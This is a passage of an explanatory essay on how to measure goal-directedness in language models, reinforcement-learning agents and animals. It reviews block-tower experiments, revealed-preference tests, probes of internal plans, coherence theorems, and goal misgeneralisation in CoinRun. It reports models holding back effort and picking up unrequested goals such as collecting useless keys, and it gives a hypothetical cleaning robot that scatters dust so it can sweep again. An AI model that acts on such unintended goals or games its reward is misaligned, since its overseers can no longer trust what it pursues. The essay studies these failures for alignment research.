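The second and third mice get the same maximum entropy score only because the observer recorded where the cheese was and not what each mouse smelled. If the causal model included the smell, the mouse with the poor nose would score 0.69, since it always goes where it smells the cheese. So the first measure can also allow for some limits on ability, if the observer knows about them and includes them in the model.

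The capability-adjusted measure requires an estimate of what the agent could do, which nobody can measure directly for a language model. Everitt and colleagues therefore chose tasks that divide into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in the separate tests.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about 10%, so it needs several to get a good estimate. With five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model, when asked only to measure blocks, does so accurately enough to build towers averaging 17 cm. If its actual towers average 16 cm,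 its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

In another task, the model gets the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, which tests how much effort it puts into reasoning. A third task adds building the towers, which the software makes harder by replacing one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserting an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

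In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. They fell short only on the tasks that involved measuring, and that shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

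The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to find a height. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Longer conversations can make models perform worse, but Everitt and colleagues found that this did not explain the drop.

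Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was their only task. When they also had to plan the arrangement, they did no better than the other models, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least on tasks involving blocks.

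Instructions had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with the encouragement it performed well below what its measured abilities allowed.

The measure relies on models making a full effort on the small tasks. A model that held back equally on the parts and on the whole would look fully goal-directed. Some of the low scores can also be explained by training. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Such a model might be pursuing several goals quite effectively, including the one in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to animals that balance a goal against saving energy.

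### Consistency without a candidate goal

Economists have a test for whether a set of choices could all serve a single goal, and the observer doesn't have to propose what that goal is. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends using it on language models, since it needs only their answers to hypothetical choices.

A shopper has £10 a day to spend on apples and loaves. On Monday an apple costs £1 and a loaf £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. She spends the full £10 each day.

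At Monday's prices, the Tuesday basket would have cost £8. She could have bought it and spent the other £2 on extra food, but she chose the Monday basket, so she seems to prefer that one. At Tuesday's prices, the Monday basket would also have cost £8, but she chose the Tuesday basket, which suggests the opposite preference. If she always prefers more food to less, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices.

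In general, if a shopper buys basket x at prices p when she could have afforded basket y, so that

p · y ≤ p · x

then x is "revealed preferred" to y. (The dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up.) The relation also carries through chains, so if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that, whenever x is revealed preferred to y, the shopper never buys y at prices that make x strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some utility function, in which more is better, explains all of them. If an agent's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent in this sense.

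Since a single slip breaks the axiom, Afriat also proposed an efficiency index from 0 to 1. Under this index, y counts as an alternative to x only if y would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the shopper above it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost £8 out of the £10 spent, so neither counts as an alternative at any lower e.

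The index can equal 1 even when the choices break the axiom, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random practically rules this out, provided that the agent always spends its whole budget. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the inconsistency. These are positive exactly when the choices break the axiom, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly.

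A high score also means little if the test is easy. If the shopper had split her £10 at random on both days, with every split equally likely, she would have contradicted herself only one time in nine. More goods and price changes make the test much harder to pass by luck. Andrews reports that researchers who gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks in 2023 found average scores above 0.997, higher than people get in comparable experiments. Those tasks involved only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 would do as well on harder ones.

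Similar tests exist for beliefs. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1 whatever the weather. An agent whose beliefs and preferences are each consistent can still make choices that don't fit the probabilities it states. A test published in 2015 by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain how an agent spreads its money over uncertain outcomes.

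None of these tests measures whether the goal is good. A shopper whose choices are perfectly consistent will pass even if she is buying ingredients for poison. The tests also don't identify exactly what she wants, because many different utility functions usually fit the same choices.

### A rock, a thermostat and a robot that shoots at blue things

Something can be perfectly consistent without being goal-directed or capable. A stone, for example, would pass any test of consistency if its staying put were treated as a choice. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a stone in place of the mouse and ask whether it craves cheese. Since the stone can do only one thing, its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. Its maximum entropy score is 0, which is correct because the stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese. The capability-adjusted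 formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

A thermostat has very little capability, but it is quite goal-directed because we can predict its switch very well by assuming that it aims to keep the room near 68°F. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that we don't need the goal to explain this behaviour. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66°F and opens when it rises to 70°F, and a single mechanism explains both. A high score for goal-directedness therefore doesn't mean that a goal is the only or best explanation.

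*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay, describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at whatever registers as blue. In an ordinary building, the hypothesis that it wants to destroy blue things predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. In a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, a robot that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector, but this one shoots at the hologram each time it enters. If someone fits a colour-reversing lens over its camera, it doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things.

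An observer could rewrite the goal as "shoot at whatever the camera registers as blue". The essay dismisses such repairs as overfitting. It argues that the robot carries out a behaviour without minimising anything, and that the goal belonged to whoever built it. The robot at least shows why a goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar conditions needs testing in unfamiliar ones. Psychologists test animals similarly by making a food reward worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

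The essay also gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence. The module understands how projectors work, but the robot keeps shooting at the hologram. How goal-directed the robot is by Everitt and colleagues' measure depends on whether the module's understanding counts as one of the robot's abilities. If it does, the robot is leaving most of its abilities unused. If it doesn't, because the module has no control over the laser, the robot may be doing as well as it can.

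In the discussion under the essay, a reader imagines a second robot that behaves exactly like the first but has an explicit goal. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that each shot will turn a blue cell another colour, and chooses its shots because it prefers fewer blue cells. This robot also fails in the hologram room, because its model is too crude to include projectors. No measure based on behaviour alone could distinguish the two robots.

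Consistency between attempts is a separate property. Under the measure used in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a robot that missed the projector in the same way every time would have an error-incoherence of zero, because its mistakes wouldn't vary.

### Looking inside the agent

An obvious remedy is to examine the model's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The model received a text description of a whole grid and had to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time. 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids, which were 7 squares wide, and 79% were optimal on the largest, which were 15 squares wide.

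An observer who sees only the model's behaviour cannot tell whether it pursued the goal less consistently on large grids or lost track of where things were. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. The probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. It reconstructed the walls poorly but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

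On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on these blurred maps. Many of the errors may therefore have come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. It is also unclear whether the model used the map that the probe found, since altering the model's activity in a single layer, at the positions the probe reads, did not change its moves.

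In another test by Arghal and colleagues, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. A measure based only on the goal in the instructions would count these detours as noise, although they follow a pattern.

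Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, took a different route. They ask whether a policy looks more like the product of optimisation or of chance:

G = P(policy | optimised for a random reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

A policy that is four times as likely to come from the first source as from the second scores 4. A stricter version compares policies optimised for sparse rewards, which only a few situations provide, with policies optimised for rewards spread everywhere. Sparse rewards should favour agents that plan far ahead. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large system, so a trained classifier estimates them.

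In small simulated environments, the policies that scored highest tended to keep many options open and avoid standing still. To approximate sparse and dense rewards in language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 on either one random token of each text or every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of model, even when tested on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the two kinds of training affect the models' internal activity differently, but the experiment didn't test the assumption that a model trained on one token per text is more goal-directed.

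### The dispute over objectivity

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

The main argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or just an end to its hunger. If every piece of cheese in the experiment is yellow cheddar, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Putting cheddar on one side and yellow soap on the other would settle whether the mouse just wants something yellow, but endless other questions would remain. For example, the mouse might want the cheese now, be happy to have it tomorrow, or want it only to keep it from another mouse.

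Goal-directedness is harder to measure when there is a second mouse. If both mice want the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. The causal diagram then contains loops, which the maximum entropy measure can't handle. Methods from game theory can, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, since most animals and many AI systems act alongside other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves acknowledge that it doesn't show there is nothing to measure.

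They don't think that looking inside a system helps much. Different systems may pursue the same goal through different internal workings, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese even though it represents only something yellow. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This suggests that a network's goal may not be easy to identify from its parameters. It is weaker evidence against the methods of Arghal and colleagues and of Xu and Rivera, who examine a network's activity while it runs.

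*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might treat human attempts to override them, argues that a measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness still involves interpretation but makes it explicit, because the score is defined relative to a stated set of candidate goals. Two observers who agree on the goals, the variables and the environment will calculate the same score for the same mouse, even if they disagree about mice in other ways. Optimisation power depends on similar choices.

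This reply seems right as far as it goes, and the two sides are closer than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. They say the measures aren't fundamentally misguided, and ask mainly that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold. Dennett's position is also compatible with both sides, since he thought that a pattern could be real and still be visible only to someone who adopts the right stance.

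The reply doesn't provide a way to choose the candidate goals. Cheese is a natural choice for the mouse. But a language model may have picked up goals nobody intended, so the important goal could be missing from the list, and the model would then get a low score for every goal on it. The choice is just as important when comparing a trained agent with an animal. An experimenter usually knows what reward the agent received in training but has to guess what the animal wants, and a bad guess will make the animal look less goal-directed than it is.

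## Whether selecting for an outcome produces agents that pursue it

If training always gave an agent the goal of earning its reward, nobody would have to guess what a trained agent was after. The reasoning behind this expectation has three premises:

1. A stronger selection process finds policies that score higher on its objective.
2. When the environment varies a lot, the policies that score highest are ones that plan towards goals.
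3. The goal that a planning agent acquires is the objective, or something close to it.

Together, these premises imply that enough training in varied mazes, with a reward for reaching doors, produces an agent that seeks doors. But each premise could fail while the others held. An agent could reach more doors just by adding reflexes, or it could plan carefully to reach red things instead of doors. The evidence supports the premise about scores fairly well. In some environments it also supports the premise about planning, but it counts against the premise about which goal the agent acquires.

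### A race in the mountains

Higher scores don't guarantee that an agent's choices are consistent with each other. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study agents built from a model that predicts actions. At each step, the model predicts which actions tend to come next in successful attempts, and the agent acts accordingly. This method contains a subtle mistake, but retraining the agent on its own attempts can correct it.

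Their example is a mountain race. The racer first chooses between a trail over a ridge and a trail through a forest, and each trail then forks. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish, but slowly. A racer who arrives by the ridge always wins a prize, one who arrives through the forest wins three times out of four, and one who falls into the chasm never wins. The best plan is to take the ridge and then the branch that leads to the finish.

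Suppose the racer starts by tossing a coin at every fork. In 80 races, it takes each trail 40 times, and wins 20 times on the ridge and 30 times in the forest. Conditioning on success means copying only the choices made in the 50 wins. Since 20 of those wins were on the ridge, the new policy takes the ridge 40% of the time.

In all 20 winning ridge races, the racer took the correct branch, so the new racer will never enter the chasm and the ridge is now safe. But the new racer is more wary of the ridge than before, choosing its first trail as if it might still toss a coin at the next fork. Karwowski and Douglas call this incoherence, meaning that the agent's current choice doesn't take account of how it will choose later.

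The remedy is to let the new racer run and condition on success again. In 100 races it now wins all 40 on the ridge and 45 of the 60 in the forest, so the ridge accounts for 40 of 85 wins, or 47%. The general rule is

new P(action) = old P(action) × q(action) / average q

where q is the chance of winning after an action if the racer keeps to its old policy, and the average is over the old policy's actions. Applying the rule again gives 54% and then 61%.

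| Rounds of conditioning | Takes the ridge | Wins | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% | infinite |
| 1 | 40% | 85% | 0.059 |
| 2 | 47% | 87% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 54% | 89% | 0.002 |
| 4 | 61% | 90% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 68% | 92% | 0.024 |

The chance of winning rises every time, even in the first round, when the racer moves away from the better trail. Karwowski and Douglas prove that it can never fall. Suppose that only the first choice changes and the later ones stay as they were. Then

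average q under the new policy = (average of q²) / (average of q)

where both averages on the right are over the old policy. The average of some squares is never less than the square of the average, so the right-hand side is at least the old average of q. The same reasoning applies to the later choices, starting from the last and working backwards. If the original policy gives every action some chance, repeated rounds approach the best possible policy.

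In environments without randomness, Karwowski and Douglas also show that k rounds of retraining are equivalent to conditioning the original policy once on a stricter standard. For the coin-tossing racer, that standard is winning k prizes in a row by the same route. The forest meets it with probability (3/4)^k, which is under 6% for k = 10, so after ten rounds the racer takes the ridge 90% of the time. Developers can therefore either train a model further or have it produce many attempts and keep the best.

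The last column of the table compares the racer with a benchmark that chooses each action in proportion to the racer's own chance of winning after it:

incoherence = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / b(a)], with b(a) proportional to q(a)^(1/δ)

Here π(a) is the racer's probability of taking action a, and b(a) is the benchmark's. The sum covers the actions at each fork, weighted by how often the racer reaches that fork. The "temperature" δ sets how decisively the benchmark favours better actions, and the table uses δ = 1. The coin-tossing racer scores infinity because it sometimes enters the chasm, which the benchmark never does.

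Incoherence falls for three rounds and then rises. At this temperature, the benchmark for a racer that has learned the correct branch is to take the ridge 57% of the time, and after the fourth round the racer takes it more often than that. Karwowski and Douglas saw the same fall and rise in simulations. They prove that incoherence disappears in the limit, as retraining continues forever and the temperature falls to zero, but incoherence measured against a fixed benchmark may still rise.

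### Coherent and wrong

An agent can have zero incoherence by this measure and still do badly. Suppose a racer always takes the forest trail, and would walk into the chasm if it were on the ridge. Since it would walk into the chasm, it is right to avoid the ridge, so its incoherence is zero, but it wins only 75% of its races. More retraining won't help, because the retraining rule multiplies the old probability of taking the ridge, which is zero, so the new probability is also zero.

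Real training rarely starts with a probability of exactly zero, but the number of attempts is limited, and an algorithm can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. Karwowski and Douglas cite experiments by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with large networks tended to succeed where the action that looked best under random play was also best under optimal play, and to fail elsewhere. The mountain race is one of the harder cases, because the forest looks better to a racer who chooses at random.

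In 140 small, randomly generated environments, Karwowski and Douglas found that this kind of mismatch was modestly correlated (0.40) with higher incoherence after one round of conditioning. Over four rounds from a random start, returns and coherence rose together, with an average correlation of 0.98. The premise that stronger selection finds higher-scoring policies therefore seems sound, provided that "stronger" includes enough exploration to find them. However, these environments had at most 122 situations, and the calculations were exact, whereas training a large network always involves approximation.

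### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers have tried to derive goal-directed behaviour from consistency alone. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, and a penny to swap an apple for a cherry. A trader can take them round this circle forever, collecting three pence each time. A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern describes the preferences of agents who avoid this and some subtler kinds of inconsistency. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising

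expected utility = Σ P(outcome) × u(outcome)

for some utility function u. One axiom, transitivity, rules out circles like the one with the fruit. Another, completeness, requires the agent to have a view on every pair of options, even if the view is that they are equally good. The argument then goes that a powerful AI won't throw pennies away, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will pursue goals.

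The last step is weak. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview by the research group AI Impacts, restates an objection by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history of behaviour above every other. For example, a robot that twitches forever perfectly maximises the utility function "twitch forever". If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing only that an AI maximises one doesn't let us predict what it will do. MacDermott and colleagues had to restrict the goals they considered for the same reason.

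*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also disagrees with Shah, and argues for a tendency towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that cares somewhat about outcomes gets less of what it cares about whenever its choices conflict, so it has a reason to remove the conflicts. This argument is plausible, but it applies only to an agent that already cares about outcomes, which the twitching robot does not.

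Training can rule out behaviour that the theorem does not. If the reward depends on how much money and fruit the agent has at the end, training will weed out circular trades, even though some utility function ranks them highest. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to avoid obvious waste in situations like those they trained in. But it applies only when the reward depends on the result. If the reward depends on how the agent acts instead, the same argument gives no reason to expect the agent to pursue outcomes.

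The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there are any "coherence theorems", meaning theorems which show that an agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have chosen another that is better by its own preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies their axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but they didn't prove that an agent who violates an axiom is liable to choose dominated strategies.

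Completeness is the axiom that an agent can most easily do without. Imagine a woman who has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, even when the Paris job comes with an extra £100. She might swap Paris plus £100 for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without the £100, leaving her £100 worse off. She can avoid this loss without forming a preference between Paris and Rome if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down.

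After making enough choices under her rule, she may behave much like someone with a complete ranking, so the practical difference could be small. The coherence theorems describe how an agent with goals should choose between gambles, but they don't show that selection will produce such an agent.

### What a general agent has to know

A more recent theorem starts from what an agent can do rather than whether its preferences are consistent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that carry out instructions in several steps. They prove that an observer can work out how such an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

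In one example, a maintenance robot is told either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot will choose whichever it is more likely to achieve, so its first move shows which is easier. The proof uses many choices of this kind.

An experimenter can estimate how often a stiff door opens by giving an agent a choice between two tasks. The agent can step left first, and then the door must open at most k times in the next ten pushes. Or it can step right first, and then the door must open more than k times. Suppose the door opens on 70% of pushes. When k is 6, stepping right is better, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, stepping left is better, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. The experimenter sees the agent switch from right to left at 7 and infers that the door opens about seven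 times in ten. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the experimenter can build a complete predictive model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that on every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability of some result and p̂ is the experimenter's estimate, then

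|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the stiff door, an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals gives an estimate within 7 percentage points of the true value. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate gives a slightly more accurate estimate if its goals have up to 1,001 sub-goals. Long tasks therefore require an agent to know its environment accurately, even if it usually fails at them. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly achieves every goal about the next step may reveal nothing about its environment.

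They also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered a good model, and the model's average error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but an agent that achieves more than half of the best possible success rate must still have knowledge of its environment.

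This result is much stronger than the coherence theorems because it rules out agents that achieve many long goals while knowing nothing about their surroundings. But it assumes an agent that already achieves whatever goals it is given, so it can't explain where such agents come from or show that they have goals of their own. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right move for every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem without planning. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. No real network could store such a table for long goals, which is a practical reason to expect planning but doesn't prove it.

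### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can test directly whether training produces planners by looking for plans inside a trained agent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. Their version had an 8-by-8 grid and four boxes, and the layout varied from puzzle to puzzle, which makes it hard to succeed by reflex. The network had no built-in simulator of the game and learned by reinforcement from 250 million moves.

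Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they trained simple probes on the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

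The way the routes changed also suggests that the network was evaluating them. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and when a shorter route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plans became more accurate. The agent became able to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the same point in training as the plans appeared.

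To test whether the agent acted on its plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They altered its internal activity to mark the short route as one it would never use and to direct it onto the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% when they made random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56–81% of attempts, but still much more often than with random changes.

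*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Certain channels in the network's memory hold its future moves, and the connections between those channels encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

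These results are the best available evidence for the premise about planning. Training produced a planner that nobody had designed, without directly rewarding planning, in an environment where planning helps. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a differently built network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a typical agent learns to plan in a typical environment. Their agent's goal is also ambiguous. In ordinary Sokoban, getting boxes onto targets always earns the reward, so an agent that wanted the boxes on the targets would make the same plans as one that wanted the reward.

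### A language model on a grid

Language models are a less direct test. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues studied, had not trained on their grids and took its goal from written instructions, so its behaviour reflects its general training. In some ways it was goal-directed. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it doesn't seem to have relied on a habit such as preferring to move right.

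Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans in the model's internal activity. Just before the model began its written reasoning, a decoder could predict its next move 42% of the time and all of its next five moves 7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% and 0.1% of the time. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to predict (66%), but sequences of five or more moves were harder to predict. The model seems to have had a rough plan, which its reasoning turned into a decision about the next step. This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments, because predicting moves from internal activity doesn't show that the activity causes them.

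An agent that plans towards the goal in its instructions can also have leanings that nobody asked for. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, which suggests such a leaning. Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key in 67% of attempts, while an agent with no preference for keys would have done so about half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on identical grids without the key (71% compared with 76%).

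### Executing adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations instead of maximising fitness. The usual example is a taste for sweet food. For most of human history, sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit, and people who liked it got more calories and left more descendants. Selection spread the taste itself, not a desire for descendants that led people to work out what to eat. Now that sugar is cheap, the taste persists even where it shortens lives.

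As in the maze with red doors, inner goals that lead to the same behaviour do equally well, and the one that is easier to build is likely to spread. A liking for a taste requires a few receptors and some wiring, whereas a desire to maximise one's genetic contribution requires a concept of genes, which no human had until recently.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. In the simplest algorithms, each update follows the rule

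change in parameters ∝ reward × ∇ log π(action)

The last term is the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to make an action more likely, and the reward only determines how far to move in that direction. The agent does not need to perceive the reward or have any concept of it. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is probably processing information about the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens whatever led the robot to put the rubbish in the bin. He compares reward to a chisel that shapes an agent's thinking, and sees no reason to assume that the agent will want reward.

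Turner's argument is a convincing reason not to take the premise about goals for granted, but it doesn't show that agents never pursue reward. An agent that understands how its training works could come to value the button itself. Some agents also pursue reward by design, such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict future rewards and searches for moves that lead to them. The argument works best for agents that learn only by having their behaviour reinforced.

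### Dust, coins and keys

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a floor-cleaning robot that training has turned into a mesa-optimiser, an agent with its own internal search. If its internal objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, it will clean well in training but, given the chance, will scatter the dust so it can sweep again. If its objective is to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust, it will also clean well until it finds a potted plant, and then it will vacuum up the soil.

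The same thing has happened in experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

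In another game, the agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had fewer keys than chests, so every key was useful. In new levels with plenty of keys, the agents kept collecting more than they could use. The language model on the grid behaved similarly, although here the tendency to collect keys came from rewards.

One way to resist the conclusion that these agents acquired the wrong goal is to deny that they had a goal at all. "Run right and jump over things" could be a set of reflexes, in which case CoinRun is instead evidence against the premise about planning. Behaviour in this game can't settle whether the agents had a goal, although they did at least keep moving to the right in levels they had never seen.

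The other response is to blame the training levels. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every level, so more training on the same levels could not have taught the agents the difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common. More varied training does bring the acquired goal closer to the objective, but it can only teach the difference between two goals if some levels reward them differently, whether by design or by luck. That is easy to arrange for a coin and a wall, but the possible goals of an agent that acts in the wider world are much harder to list.

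### When the best inner reward is not fitness

In CoinRun, the agents' goal differed from the objective because nothing in training distinguished the two. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a deeper reason for a difference, which holds even if selection works perfectly. They imagine a designer, or evolution, that cares only about fitness but can choose the reward from which an agent learns during its life. The best choice is

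r* = the reward r that maximises E[fitness of an agent that learns from r]

No reward could do better than fitness itself for an agent with unlimited time and foresight, but a limited agent often does better with a different reward.

A squirrel that can only think one day ahead and cares only about survival has no reason to hide nuts on an autumn afternoon instead of napping, because neither choice affects whether it will be alive tomorrow. With the survival rates from the earlier invented example, napping gives it a 50% chance of surviving the winter. An equally short-sighted squirrel that enjoys hiding nuts has a 60% chance, even though hiding nuts is worthless in itself, because the enjoyment makes up for its lack of foresight.

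Singh and colleagues found the same effect in simulations by testing many possible rewards and keeping those that led to the highest fitness. In one simulation, an agent lived on a grid with two boxes, and its fitness was how much it ate. There was no food in the first half of its life, and then food began to appear inside closed boxes. The best rewards were for opening boxes as well as eating. They led the agent to open empty boxes in the first half of its life, which did nothing for its fitness at the time but taught it how to get the food that appeared later. An agent rewarded only for eating had no incentive to learn this in advance.

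In another simulation, the agent could eat bait or use it to catch fish, which added far more to its fitness. Agents with long lives did best with a reward that made them value fish. When life was too short to learn fishing, the best reward made them prefer bait, because agents that tried to fish would have kept failing until they died. The best inner reward depended on what the agent had time to learn, even though the measure of fitness stayed the same.

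For limited agents, then, stronger selection can favour goals that differ from the objective, which is the opposite of what the premise about goals predicts. As agents get better at learning and planning, these substitute goals should lose their advantage, and selection should favour goals closer to the objective. But this requires selection to keep adjusting the goals as abilities grow. Humans became able to plan decades ahead, and then to make sugar and contraceptives, probably much faster than selection could change what they enjoy. An AI system could be in a similar position if its abilities increase after training has fixed its goals.

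## How consistently evolved organisms pursue goals

Natural selection seems to have given animals substitute goals, such as eating sweet food, instead of the goal of leaving many descendants. An animal could pursue these substitutes very consistently, or it could waver and undo its own progress. Biologists have tested this consistency mostly with food and water, which are easy to measure and which animals reliably want.

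### A worm between two streams

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with only 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested its choices against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists apply to shoppers. In the worm's case, effort took the place of money. The worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and each contraction takes in about the same volume of liquid.

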